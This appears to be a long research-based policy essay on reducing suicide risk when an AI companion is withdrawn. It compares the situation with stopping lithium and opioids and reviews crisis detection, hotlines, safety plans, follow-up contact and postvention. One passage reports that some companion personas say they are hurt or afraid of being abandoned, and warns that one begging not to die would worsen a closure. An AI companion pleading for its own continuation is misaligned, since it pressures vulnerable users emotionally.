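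These figures roughly separate the loss of lithium's benefit from the shock of stopping. If patients had only lost lithium's protection, their risk should have risen about 6.4-fold, back to its level before treatment. It rose 20-fold, to about three times that level. Stopping slowly reduced the rise but left much of it. Fast stoppers had twice the risk of slow ones, so for the average rise to be 20-fold, the slow stoppers' risk must have risen at least tenfold from its level during treatment.

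The same group had found a similar pattern earlier. In *Lithium Treatment and Risk of Suicidal Behavior in Bipolar Disorder Patients*, Tondo and Baldessarini reported that suicidal acts among 310 patients were more frequent in the first year after stopping lithium than later or before treatment began. In *Effects of Lithium Treatment and its Discontinuation on Suicidal Behavior*, Baldessarini, Tondo and Hennen reviewed published studies and concluded that stopping abruptly was particularly dangerous.

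Other researchers' results are less clear. A Swedish study, *Clinical course and need for hospital admission after lithium discontinuation*, found no significant difference in hospital admissions between patients who stopped rapidly and those who stopped gradually, but it did not count suicidal acts. The 70% of patients who stopped rapidly were also less likely to have consulted a doctor first. Someone who is becoming ill may stop abruptly because of the illness, which would make abrupt stopping look more dangerous than it is. Baldessarini's group has tried to avoid this problem by leaving out patients who already seemed to be falling ill when they stopped. A study of American veterans, *Suicide risk in Veterans Health Administration patients with mental health diagnoses*, could not establish how much of the higher suicide risk after stopping lithium came from stopping itself.

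Biology also limits the comparison with companions. The brain adapts to a drug taken for years, and when the drug is suddenly stopped, those adaptations remain with nothing to balance them. This effect, called rebound, could explain why the risk rises above its old level. *Discontinuation of maintenance treatment in bipolar disorder* (Suppes, Baldessarini and colleagues, 1993) found that patients were at very high risk of a new episode within months of stopping, even after several years of stability, and that stopping gradually markedly reduced this risk. A slower reduction presumably gives the brain time to readjust. A chatbot leaves no chemical in the body, so there is no similar reason to expect two weeks, or any other period, to be long enough to end its use safely.

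However, research on companions could repeat a mistake that Tondo and Baldessarini warn about. Some studies compare patients taking lithium with patients who have stopped. If stopping is itself dangerous, this comparison makes lithium look more protective than it is. Similarly, if researchers compare people who still have a companion with people who have just lost one, they might conclude that the companion prevented crises when the withdrawal caused them.

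### Opioids

Oliva, Bowe and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, studied 1.4 million patients in the US veterans' health service, 2,887 of whom died by overdose or suicide. Stopping opioids was associated with a higher risk of death, and the risk increased with the length of treatment. The hazard ratio was 1.7 for people treated for up to 30 days and 6.8 for those treated for more than 400 days. Deaths rose immediately after patients stopped and then declined over three to 12 months.

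Oliva and Trafton (2023) explained in a later presentation, *Data and Design*, that the study had not measured how quickly patients stopped, or why, so it doesn't show that stopping suddenly is worse than stopping slowly. The pattern by length of treatment also may not apply to AI companions, since among divorced Swedes the shortest marriages were associated with the highest risk of a suicide attempt.

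*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) used insurance claims from about 200,000 Americans on stable, long-term opioid treatment to directly compare patients who stayed on their dose, tapered it (reduced it by at least 15%) or stopped abruptly. The researchers left out anyone with signs of opioid misuse, because doctors may be more likely to reduce the dose of patients who are already in trouble. The suicidal events in the table are thoughts and attempts recorded in medical claims over about 11 months, not deaths.

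| | Stable dose | Taper | Abrupt stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a suicidal event | 0.63% | 0.73% | 0.98% |
| Risk relative to a stable dose (95% interval) | 1 | 1.16 (1.01–1.30) | 1.55 (0.99–2.13) |
| Median dose in the ninth month, as a share of the original | 100% | 69% | 0% |

Tapering was associated with about 10 extra suicidal events per 10,000 patients, and abrupt stopping with about 35. This difference could be due to chance, because fewer than 2% of the treatment periods ended abruptly and the two confidence intervals overlap. When the researchers counted patients only for as long as they kept to one course, overdoses and suicidal events together were slightly more common with tapering (1.15%) than with abrupt stopping (1.03%), though this difference could also be due to chance.

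The comparison is also limited because most patients who tapered were still taking about two-thirds of their original dose nine months later, as the last row of the table shows. The study therefore compared reducing the dose with stopping it, rather than stopping gradually with stopping suddenly. Similarly, users who have only an hour a day with their companion may be coping because they still have it, and the hardest part may come later.

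Tapering opioids seemed more harmful in other studies. Agnoli, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, found that patients had 7.6 mental health crises per 100 person-years after tapering, compared with 3.3 in periods without it, according to the abstract in Physician's Weekly. Faster tapers looked worse, with 18% more crises for each additional 10% in the monthly rate of reduction. But patients at every speed above the slowest had more crises than the slowest group, so the danger wasn't confined to rapid tapers. The effect may also last. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, found that the crisis rate one to two years after a taper began was still 52% higher than before it.

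Larochelle and colleagues suspect that the high estimates in earlier studies came partly from differences between the patients. Some of the harm could still be real, because a slow reduction can mean months of worsening pain. Tapering may also lead to patients losing their doctor. The CDC (2022) guideline on prescribing opioids cites research in which care often ended altogether after tapering.

Some studies found fewer overdoses after tapering. In a Canadian study, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, patients who stopped had more overdoses, but among people with an opioid use disorder who weren't receiving medication for it, those who tapered had fewer than those who continued. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found fewer overdoses among patients who began to taper within three months of becoming long-term, high-dose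 users. Ending something may be easier before a person depends on it. Neither result concerns suicide, however, and CDC describes a study in which stopping high-dose opioids was associated with more suicide but fewer overdoses. Withdrawing an AI companion could likewise reduce one risk to a user while increasing another.

These ratios can't be applied to chatbots, because opioid withdrawal is a physical illness and the pain that led to the prescription may return. The veterans' health service's response is more useful. Oliva and Trafton advise clinicians to monitor patients closely for at least three months after they stop taking opioids, and to preserve the clinical relationship. On this view, continued contact matters more than the speed of the ending.

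### Planned transfers and the end of therapy

*Effect of managed transition on mental health outcomes for young people* (Singh, Tuomainen and colleagues, 2023) reports on MILESTONE, a randomised trial that tested whether preparation helps when the date of an ending is already fixed. Child mental health services usually stop treating people at about 18, and many who still need care never reach an adult service. The researchers randomly assigned 40 services in eight European countries to usual care or "managed transition". In the managed transition group, they trained clinicians, identified patients close to the age limit and assessed what each needed next. The clinician received a summary to discuss with the young person and attach to any referral.

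After 15 months, the 241 young people in the managed group scored 1.1 points lower than the 552 in usual care on a 52-point scale of mental health problems (interval 0.1 to 2.1). The improvement was small, and the assessors knew which group each person was in. The researchers found no difference in how often suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other serious events occurred, though a trial of this size could easily miss a difference in suicide attempts. The intervention cost €17 to €65 per person, plus training.

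*The effect of managed transition on the proportion of young people transitioning* (Rowland, Winsper and colleagues, 2026) also found that 25% of the managed group were in an adult service at 15 months, compared with 14% in usual care. After the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, severity and location, this difference could have been due to chance. Among those who needed further care, the figures were 32% and 16%, and the evidence for a difference was stronger. But the researchers defined need partly by symptoms at 15 months, which the intervention could already have changed, so this comparison is less reliable than one between the original randomised groups.

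Both groups in MILESTONE faced the same kind of age limit, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of ending care suddenly or gradually. It supports asking people what they will need and helping them get it. Before a closure, an AI company could cheaply ask users whether they have anyone else to talk to. Helping them find support is harder because no adult service is set up to take over from a chatbot. Even in MILESTONE, where adult services existed, only about a third of the young people who needed further care were in one 15 months later, though some had stayed with their child service.

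Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should prepare clients for the end of therapy and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the client or an insurer makes this impossible. They should also plan for interruptions such as their own illness or death, and some therapists name a colleague to contact their clients if that happens. A small AI company could similarly pay a third party in advance to notify users and keep their data available if the company goes bankrupt.

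An ethics code sets out what a profession considers right, but it is not evidence that planned endings prevent suicide. Research on therapists who die or leave suddenly is mostly interviews and case reports, which can describe a client's shock but not how often a crisis follows. The code also does not require therapy to always end slowly. Psychologists should stop treatment that is harming a client, and may stop at once if a client threatens them.

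### Advance notice

Notice gives users time to say goodbye, save what they want and tell someone what is happening. There is little evidence that it helps. In one experiment, warning people before a session with an AI ended reduced their sense of loss, but Do and colleagues found no clear difference on companion forums between disruptions with and without notice. No study supports a particular length of notice.

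A countdown could also prolong dread. Distress may begin with the announcement and return on the last day, and someone already thinking of suicide could come to see the closing date as a deadline. These risks are a reason for companies to offer support from the day of the announcement, but not a strong reason to keep the closure secret, since users who learn of it too late can't prepare.

Companies should also keep to the date they announce. A reprieve relieves users but teaches them that protest may work, and they may spend the next notice period campaigning instead of preparing. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 probably had this effect on some GPT-4o users. A company that isn't sure about a closure could say so and promise a minimum notice period if it decides to go ahead.

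Users could choose their own last day within the notice period. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend giving users control over endings because people who ended the relationship themselves wrote about it with more closure. However, many of those people had probably decided they were ready to leave. Choosing a day within a company's deadline may not bring the same closure, but the choice would be easy to offer and would let users avoid a birthday or an anniversary.

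### Shrinking time limits

Daily limits that tighten over several weeks, like those Character.AI set for teenagers, are the closest equivalent to a taper. They could help users find other ways to spend their time while they still have the companion. No published study has compared them with an ordinary notice period, and the lithium results are weak support for them because losing a companion involves no biological rebound for a taper to prevent.

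Each cut to a user's time with the companion may feel like a new loss. A limit can also make the remaining minutes more precious, so that a user plans the day around them. The most serious danger is that time runs out while someone is describing suicidal thoughts. A company could let such conversations continue past the limit, but some users might then learn to mention suicide to get more time. A separate route to human help, open at all hours, would be better.

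Some people find a clean break easier. One Reddit user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues set strict rules for giving up a companion, including no "one last message" and no search for a replacement. The user also stressed that it was important not to deal with the loss alone. A compulsory taper would have made those rules harder to follow, so companies should let users end the taper early.

### Archives and data export

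A read-only archive lets users keep a record of the relationship after the companion stops replying. They don't have to rush to copy everything before the deadline, and the archive may comfort them as old letters do. Because an archive can't answer, it is also less ambiguous than a companion that still replies but has changed.

An archive of past conversations could encourage rumination. A user might reread the same ones every night, and would then suffer a second loss when the archive closed. In the Dual Process Model of grief, an archive helps users face the loss but not get on with the rest of life. A company could reduce the problem by not sending reminders or "memories" from the archive, and by letting users download it and close it whenever they like.

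Data export goes further because it gives users material to rebuild the companion elsewhere. The forum study by Do and colleagues can't separate the effect of data export from the effects of other practical help. Some rebuilt companions keep failing, but one user reported "partially" recreating a companion on Google's Gemini.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues list moving chat histories to another platform as one of the repair attempts that can trap people. Withholding the data would still be a poor solution, because users who want to rebuild a companion will try anyway, from screenshots and memory, and those who only want a keepsake would lose it. A company could instead provide the export and state plainly that another model may behave differently even with the same history. It should also warn users that the new app may have weaker protections in a crisis.

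### A successor persona

A successor keeps some support in place when the old companion is withdrawn. The user still has something to talk to at night, and the service can still respond if the user mentions suicide. The MILESTONE trial gives modest evidence for passing information to whoever takes over, but its participants moved from one clinician to another, and nobody told them that the new clinician was the same person as the old one.

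A successor is most likely to do harm when users are told that the companion is unchanged. De Freitas and colleagues found that people mourned even an imagined improvement. One ChatGPT user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the GPT-5 versions of an "AI family" to keep every memory, but wrote that "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with". Another said that an upgrade had "possessed" a companion, who could no longer speak as herself. If the successor uses the old name and claims to remember the relationship, the user may spend months trying to bring the original back.

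Giving the new persona a different name by default, and having it say that it is a new model with access to past chats, would probably be safer. Users could then decide whether to share those chats with it. Some would find this colder than a seamless change, and those who never noticed earlier updates might be upset needlessly. A company could test both approaches on small groups before retiring the old persona.

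An option to restore the old companion reduced mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but only a company that still runs the old model can offer that option. A temporary option also postpones the loss. Restoration makes most sense when a company has changed a companion by mistake and can repair it permanently.

### Farewells and designs for closure

A farewell conversation marks a clear end, unlike a silent change of model. Soulmate's users said goodbye in the app's last week. Users in China and GPT-4o protesters who missed the chance to say goodbye regretted it. Nobody knows whether saying goodbye affects later distress, because none of these accounts compares similar people who did and did not say goodbye.

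What the companion says as it is withdrawn is a risk. Knox and colleagues report that Replika users felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and that some companions say they are hurt or afraid when this happens. A companion that begged not to die would make a closure much worse, and one that promised to meet the user again somewhere could be dangerous for a suicidal person. Companies should therefore test farewells, including with scripted users who say they can't go on, and shouldn't leave the wording to the persona.

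One alternative is to tell users a gentler story about the companion's departure. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected pets died, but some well-kept pets found a partner and left without dying. The researchers suggest that a happy departure like this could reduce distress. However, a user who believes the companion is living happily elsewhere has a reason to look for it. The story is also untrue, and an adult who later realises this may feel deceived.

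Poonsiriwong and colleagues prefer an unmistakable ending. They propose four design principles: closure instead of ambiguous loss, restoration instead of rumination, practice instead of artificial intimacy, and relatedness instead of dependency. The last two apply for as long as the companion is in use. Role-play would be clearly fictional and serve as practice for talking to people, and the app would steer users towards human relationships long before any shutdown.

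They illustrate the principles with mock-ups in which the companion is a cloud, since people already expect clouds to disappear. In one, after a user reaches out to a friend, the app invites the user to consider ending the connection with the cloud. In another, the cloud suggests saying goodbye and describes the relationship as having "a beginning, a middle, and an end". Later screens show a collective farewell ritual and what the user has achieved with other people, such as introducing themselves to new classmates.

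The researchers offer these examples for designers to discuss and did not test them on users. They best suit someone who is already doing well. A lonely user who has made no new friends would see little on the achievements screen and might take that as proof of failure. The ritual also reminds users that the companion wasn't real, which makes the ending clear but may feel like another dismissal to people whose friends have already dismissed their grief. A company that closes in a hurry can't give its users months of social practice. Closure is the one principle of the four that it could apply at short notice.

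### When to withdraw a companion at once

Doctors who favour stopping a drug gradually make exceptions for emergencies. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, a review of the drug's effects on the kidneys, favours reducing the dose gradually unless the patient has a problem such as toxic lithium levels or acute kidney injury. The veterans' guideline on opioids that Oliva and Trafton quote also advises against stopping abruptly unless there are immediate safety concerns.

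The equivalent for a companion is a model that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts or confirms their delusions. On the earlier assumptions, three months of continued use would do as much harm as a sudden withdrawal if it raised suicide risk by about 33%. A model that agrees with a user's reasons for dying could easily raise that person's risk by more than this, even if its effect on most users is far smaller. It would then be safer to act immediately for the person in danger and give everyone else notice.

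A company that needs to act immediately could block the dangerous behaviour or switch the user to a safer model the same day, while leaving the account and past chats in place. The change would still feel abrupt, and the user might see the new model as an intruder, but they would keep their history. If the conversations feed a delusion, even an archive may be harmful, and a clinician or relative should ideally help decide whether the user keeps it. The first days without the chatbot can be dangerous, as in Joe Ceccanti's case, so someone should be with the person, but this danger doesn't justify leaving them with a chatbot that agrees with their delusions.

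An emergency also has to be recent to justify giving no warning. If a company has known about a danger for months, it has had time to restrict the model, prepare support and tell its users. Closing suddenly after that delay exposes users to both the original danger and the risks of abrupt withdrawal.

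## Crisis routing and follow-up contact

Showing a crisis-line number to a user in danger probably prevents only a small share of suicide attempts, because most people drop out between being detected as at risk and getting help. The evidence is better for writing a safety plan with someone and phoning them over the following months. In either case, a company has to act before it withdraws a companion, while it can still easily reach its users.

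### Detecting a crisis

Koko is an app on which strangers help each other cope with stress. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) covers 39,450 people who joined it in 2017. Morris co-founded the company. Software checked each post for signs of a crisis and sent uncertain cases to three human moderators, who answered in a little over a minute on average.

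In tests, Koko's software caught 64% of the posts that trained coders had labelled as a crisis and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. About 90% of the posts it flagged were real crises, but that figure depends on how common crises are. The published results imply that crises made up roughly a fifth of the test posts, whereas OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Among 100,000 such users, equally accurate software would find 96 of the 150 people in danger and wrongly flag about 2,000 others, so only one in 22 flagged people would be in danger.

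Today's language models should do better than software from 2017, but false alarms would still be a problem because true cases are rare. Even if a model wrongly flagged only one user in 1,000, about half of its alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate per user could also be higher than the rate per message, because someone who writes to a companion all day gives the software many chances to make a mistake.

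A false alarm does little harm if the user only sees a helpline number, but much more if the company calls the police. Koko was cautious and asked flagged users whether the flag was right. About 66% agreed that they were in a crisis, 18% said the software had misread them, and 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Of the users who said they were misread and answered a follow-up question, 41% had tried a crisis service. A company should therefore keep the offer of help on the screen even when a user says they don't need it.

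A chatbot also has to respond well once it recognises a crisis. None of the 29 commercial chatbots in the test described earlier did so adequately, though newer general models have scored higher in scripted conversations. A test of only messages from people in danger can't measure how often a chatbot raises a false alarm, so before a withdrawal a company should also test its system on messages from users who are grieving but not suicidal. It could then publish the share of crises the system missed and the share of alarms that were false.

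### Getting people to accept help

Koko's software flagged 1,580 users, all of whom saw a list of crisis services. Koko randomly assigned about half of them to an extra step, in which a bot asked how likely they were to use the services. Only 22% answered "very likely". The others could choose what was putting them off and read a short reply. For instance, people who feared a visit from the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

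About 11 hours later, 49% of users who received the extra step said they had tried a crisis service, compared with 40% of the others. Only 41% of the flagged users answered the follow-up questions, and if everyone who didn't answer had not tried a crisis service, the figures would be 21% and 16%. Jaroszewski and colleagues also relied on users' own reports and did not measure whether anyone felt less suicidal or made fewer attempts.

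The most common reason people gave, chosen by 53%, was "I just want to chat". A companion lets them do that at any hour and for as long as they like, while a crisis line is for a single conversation with a stranger. People also said they didn't want anyone to call the police (43%) or that their thoughts were too intense (31%). A company could answer these objections in its closure notice instead of printing only a phone number.

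Cohen, Dobias and colleagues also worked with Koko, on a randomised trial of a single-session intervention embedded in social media (*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, 2023). They point out that many platforms automatically show hotlines to people who search for or post about suicide. A Motherboard report quoted on downes.ca criticised a Koko experiment, apparently this trial, for running as "nonhuman subjects research", which left participants without some safety and privacy protections. Morris argued that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part. That may be true, but users losing a companion already resent a decision made without them, so a company has a particular reason to ask before experimenting on them.

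De Beaumont's *How do Americans seek help in mental health crises* describes a study in which most American adults who had been in a crisis sought help, but few used 988 or a mobile crisis team. They preferred doctors and therapists they already knew, or informal support. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports a survey of adults under 50 in which far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. Someone who loses one chatbot may therefore look for another before calling anyone, and how that chatbot handles a crisis could matter more than the hotline number in the closure notice.

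### What crisis lines achieve

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either "a lot" (70%) or "a little" (19%). The calls took place in 2020 and 2021, before the line adopted the number 988.

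These answers probably make the service look more effective than it is. The study had no comparison group, and callers can't know what they would have done otherwise. Counsellors asked permission at the end of the call and left out anyone who needed emergency services, so the interviews missed some of the people in most danger. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, a review, likewise found that all nine of its studies of telephone lines reported less distress after calls, although they measured distress in very different ways.

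Callers can still be in danger after a call brings relief. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, 41% of callers had thought about killing themselves again since the call. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed up 1,656 high-risk young callers to a Chinese hotline, and 17% of them attempted suicide or committed another suicidal act within a year.

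The conversation seems to matter more than a referral. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, worked through problems with them and helped them stay safe were less likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards. Receiving a referral to mental health services had no detectable link with any outcome. Cause and effect are uncertain, since callers who were already recovering may have remembered their counsellor more warmly. Still, a chatbot that gives a phone number is doing something closer to making a referral than to having that kind of conversation.

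The fall in suicides among young Americans after 988's launch is indirect evidence that crisis lines save lives. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were 18% lower than projected in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), and 11% lower in the ten where they rose least (by 24%). The difference is consistent with an effect of 988, but an 11% fall in the states with the least growth in calls suggests that much of the decline had other causes. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that states where more people use 988 may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally.

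### How the losses multiply

The table follows 1,000 hypothetical users who are in a suicidal crisis while a company prepares to withdraw their AI companion. For each user to get help, the company's software has to detect the danger, the user has to notice the offer of help and try the service, and a counsellor has to answer. Two of the rates are assumptions, and the others come from services that differ from an AI companion.

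| Step | Illustrative rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the crisis | 64%, as in Koko's tests | 640 |
| The user notices the offer | 90%, assumed | 576 |
| The user tries a crisis service | 40%, as Koko users reported without the extra step | 230 |
| A counsellor answers | 90%, the rate for 988 calls in September 2025 | 207 |
| The contact prevents an attempt | 30% of attempts, assumed | – |

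If all 1,000 people were equally likely to attempt suicide, preventing 30% of attempts among the 207 who got through would prevent about 6% of attempts overall. If the Koko users who didn't answer the follow-up questions had tried no service, only 83 people would get through, and 2.5% of attempts would be prevented.

The weakest step is getting people to try the service. Answering every call would raise the number who get through from 207 to 230, while an increase in uptake like the one in Koko's trial (from 40% to 49%) would raise it to 254. Detection is the next weakest step, but a company can partly avoid this problem by showing all its users how to get help.

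The calculation could be too optimistic, because suicidal feelings sometimes lead people to refuse help. If the people in most danger drop out first, the 207 who reach a counsellor will include fewer of those who would have made an attempt. But some of the remaining 793 will call a friend or therapist, or find a crisis line on their own.

### Safety plans and follow-up calls

A safety plan is a short list, written in the person's own words, of things they can do and people they can contact when they feel suicidal. Barbara Stanley and colleagues evaluated these plans in 2018 in emergency departments run by the US veterans' health service. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they compared 1,186 patients at five hospitals, who received a plan and an average of 3.7 phone calls after going home, with 454 patients at four other hospitals, who received usual care.

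Patients who received the plan and the calls had about half as much suicidal behaviour over the next six months, and twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment, according to the 2025 review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. The study was not randomised, although the review calls it a randomised trial. The researchers chose the comparison hospitals afterwards, so other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the result. In the review's pooled estimate for adults, safety planning reduced suicidal behaviour by 43% (interval 20% to 59%). The review describes the evidence for young people as more limited.

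The trial that most resembles a planned withdrawal took place in two American jails. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 800 suicidal people awaiting trial to enhanced standard care, either alone or with a safety plan. A clinician wrote the plan with each person before release, while they were still easy to reach, then tried to phone them at least four times over the next six months.

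The researchers followed the 655 people who were released. Those with a plan averaged 1.8 suicide events a year, compared with 3.1 in the other group, a reduction of 42% (interval 22% to 55%). These events included deaths, attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicide-related hospital stays.

However, the plan doesn't seem to have prevented many first events. About 55% of people with a plan had at least one event during the year, compared with 53% of those without, and the two groups didn't detectably differ in how soon the first event occurred. The clearest difference was in the share of people with ten or more events, which was 3.5% with a plan and 8.6% without. The main worry about withdrawing a companion is a first crisis within days, so the 42% probably overstates what a similar programme would achieve in that period.

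Hospital trials also support follow-up by phone. Brown University (2017) reported on nearly 1,400 suicidal patients in eight emergency departments. Those who received additional screening, safety planning and periodic calls were 20% less likely to attempt suicide than those who received standard care, and made 30% fewer attempts in total. All these programmes combined a plan with phone calls, so their results don't separate the effects of the two. A form that a user fills in once, with no follow-up call, might do much less.

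*Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* found that a safety plan doesn't suit everyone who calls the line. A companion user's plan may also tell them to talk to the companion, which they can't do once it is withdrawn. When a closure is announced, therapists should ask whether a client's plan does this, and the company could ask users to check any plan they already have. Users should also keep a copy outside the app, since a plan stored in a conversation with the companion could disappear when they need it.

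### Caring letters

Caring letters are brief messages that express concern and require nothing from the recipient. They cost far less than phone calls, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001), Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom tested them on 843 people who had refused further care after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal feelings. These patients may resemble companion users who would not see a therapist.

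In *Post-Crisis Suicide Prevention Without Therapy*, Motto and Bostrom report that the people who received letters had a lower suicide rate than those who didn't in each of the five years that the letters were sent. After the letters stopped, the two groups' rates converged. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a review of suicide prevention, credits the letters with reducing suicides. But the numbers were small, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Over the five years, 15 of the 389 people who received letters died by suicide (3.9%), compared with 21 of the 454 who didn't (4.6%).

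Later results are mixed. *Can postdischarge follow-up contacts prevent suicide and suicidal behavior* reviewed 11 reports on letters, calls and other contacts. Five showed a significant reduction in suicidal behaviour, four had mixed results and two showed no preventive effect.

The largest study found no fewer suicide attempts among people who were sent letters. For *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) sent nine letters over a year to veterans who had contacted a crisis line. About 7.7% of the recipients attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.8% of earlier callers who had received no letters. The researchers randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the letters, which made no difference. The comparison with earlier callers is weaker because the two groups called at different times.

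Recipients were also more likely to use mental health care, but only after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Without that adjustment, a smaller share of recipients had an outpatient mental health visit (71% against 75%). Veterans had never met the people who signed their letters, which may be why the letters didn't help more.

Follow-up letters from the company that closed a companion could make things worse, because many users blame the company. Signing the letters with the companion's name would also be a mistake, because it would suggest that the companion still exists and encourage attempts to bring it back. An independent organisation would be a better sender, and it should tell users from the start how many letters to expect, so that the end of the letters doesn't come as another abrupt loss.

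### Arranging follow-up before the service ends

A company may still have users' email addresses after a shutdown, but many people will ignore a message from a service they no longer use. The company should therefore ask users for consent to follow-up, and how they prefer to be contacted, while the companion is still running. It could pass those details to an independent crisis organisation, without making access to the companion depend on consent.

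Experience elsewhere suggests that many people would accept follow-up contact. When crisis-line counsellors asked suicidal callers whether researchers could contact them, 77% agreed. Only 70 of the more than 94,000 veterans in the main comparison of letter signatories asked to stop receiving letters. In the jail trial, 86% of people with a plan took at least one follow-up call, though only 27% took four or more. Companion users might be less willing, because the request would come from a company they are angry with rather than from someone who had just helped them.

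The first contact should come quickly, since suicide risk after a partner's death or a hospital stay is highest in the first week. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* cites research finding that patients who received care within seven days of leaving hospital had a lower risk of suicide. This is weak evidence that early appointments help, because the patients who attend them may already be doing better than those who don't. The same article reports that 42% of adolescents who attempt suicide miss their first appointment afterwards, so scheduling an appointment and waiting for the person to arrive is not enough.

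Follow-up calls would take considerable staff time. If 1% of the 800,000 people who may have lost GPT-4o had asked for four half-hour calls each, counsellors would have spent 16,000 hours on the phone, about as much as 100 people work in a month. OpenAI could afford this, but a small company closing because it has run out of money could not, unless it had set funds aside earlier.

Follow-up contact could prevent at least as many attempts as crisis routing. If a fifth of the users in danger signed up and the calls prevented 40% of their attempts, attempts would fall by 8% overall, compared with 6% in the routing example. Both figures are guesses about people nobody has studied. Follow-up also continues after the companion has gone, and it doesn't depend on software having noticed the danger.

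### Privacy and emergency contacts

A list of users who may be suicidal is extremely sensitive, particularly if creditors could later sell the company's data. The company should pass on no more than a name, a contact route and whatever the user agrees to share, and then delete its own copy. The follow-up organisation doesn't need users' conversations with the companion, and users may be more willing to sign up if they know those won't be passed on.

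Chinese rules require companion services to collect emergency contacts, and Austin Gordon's mother wants a court to require OpenAI to notify them. An alert could bring someone to a user's door within minutes, which a helpline number cannot do. It could also reveal a relationship the user has kept secret, or bring in a relative who is contributing to the crisis. If software raises 20 false alarms for every real one, many families will receive frightening messages for no reason and may ignore a real one.

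Users who expect an alert may stop mentioning suicide, and Koko users' fear of police suggests this would be common. A company could reduce the risk by letting adults choose their own contact, telling them exactly what would trigger an alert, and having a trained person review each case before sending one. During a notice period, it could also ask users whether they want that contact to know the closing date. This would prompt someone to check on them without anyone having to detect a crisis.

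### Crisis lines on the closing date

Closing a popular AI companion could overwhelm a crisis line if every user saw its number on the same night. The 988 crisis line received about 7,100 texts and online chats a day in September 2025, according to figures in *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. If 800,000 Americans lost a companion and 1% of them texted or chatted with 988 that day, the volume would more than double.

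Companion users are used to typing, but 988 handles surges in texts less well than surges in calls. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average wait never exceeded 39 seconds for calls, but ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts. In the worst month, about 30% of online chats went unanswered. Officials partly blamed a surge in June and July 2024 for longer waits and lower answer rates. Centres have little spare capacity, as about three in four reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows and the Mental Health*.

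The company should still show the crisis line's number, but warn the line and spread out the demand. If the company closed accounts in ten groups on different days, the same 8,000 contacts would add about 11% to each day's texts and chats. It could also close them on weekday mornings, because some states don't staff their local text and chat services around the clock. The company could run its own support desk for users who are sad or angry but not in crisis.

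Before the 988 line began routing calls by the caller's location, its administrator estimated how many more calls each state would receive and made plans with the states facing the largest increases, according to GAO. A companion company could help the administrator prepare in the same way by sharing, a few weeks ahead, its closing dates and the number of users in each state, without identifying anyone.

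## Postvention and the risk of contagion

Support for people bereaved by suicide eases grief in some cases, but researchers don't know whether it prevents further suicides. It would suit a community of AI companion users that had lost a member to suicide. Some of the same practices might also help when a company withdraws a companion and no user has died, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### What postvention involves

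The American psychologist Edwin Shneidman, a founder of the scientific study of suicide, coined the word "postvention" in the late 1960s. In a 1972 text quoted in *Progress in Postvention*, he wrote that communities should routinely care for people bereaved by suicide, and called this "prevention for the next decade and for the next generation". He was thinking mainly of their grief. *Responding to suicide*, RACGP's guidance for Australian family doctors, now also lists reducing suicide risk as an aim of postvention.

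*Provide for Immediate and Long-Term Postvention*, from the American suicide prevention centre SPRC, cites an estimate that 115 people are exposed to each suicide, one in five of whom report a devastating impact or a major disruption to their lives. Most of the 115 need only information, while a few may need a clinician.

*Suicide Postvention Guidelines* (Mirick, McCauley and Berkowitz, 2024) advises communities, schools and workplaces to have a plan before anyone dies. In a typical school plan, a small team confirms the death and asks the family what it may tell others. Teachers then inform their classes using the same short statement, which leaves out the method. Staff list the students likely to be worst affected, such as close friends and anyone who has been suicidal before, and approach them without waiting to be asked. Every student learns where to find help, some meet a counsellor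 in small groups, and a few go on to treatment.

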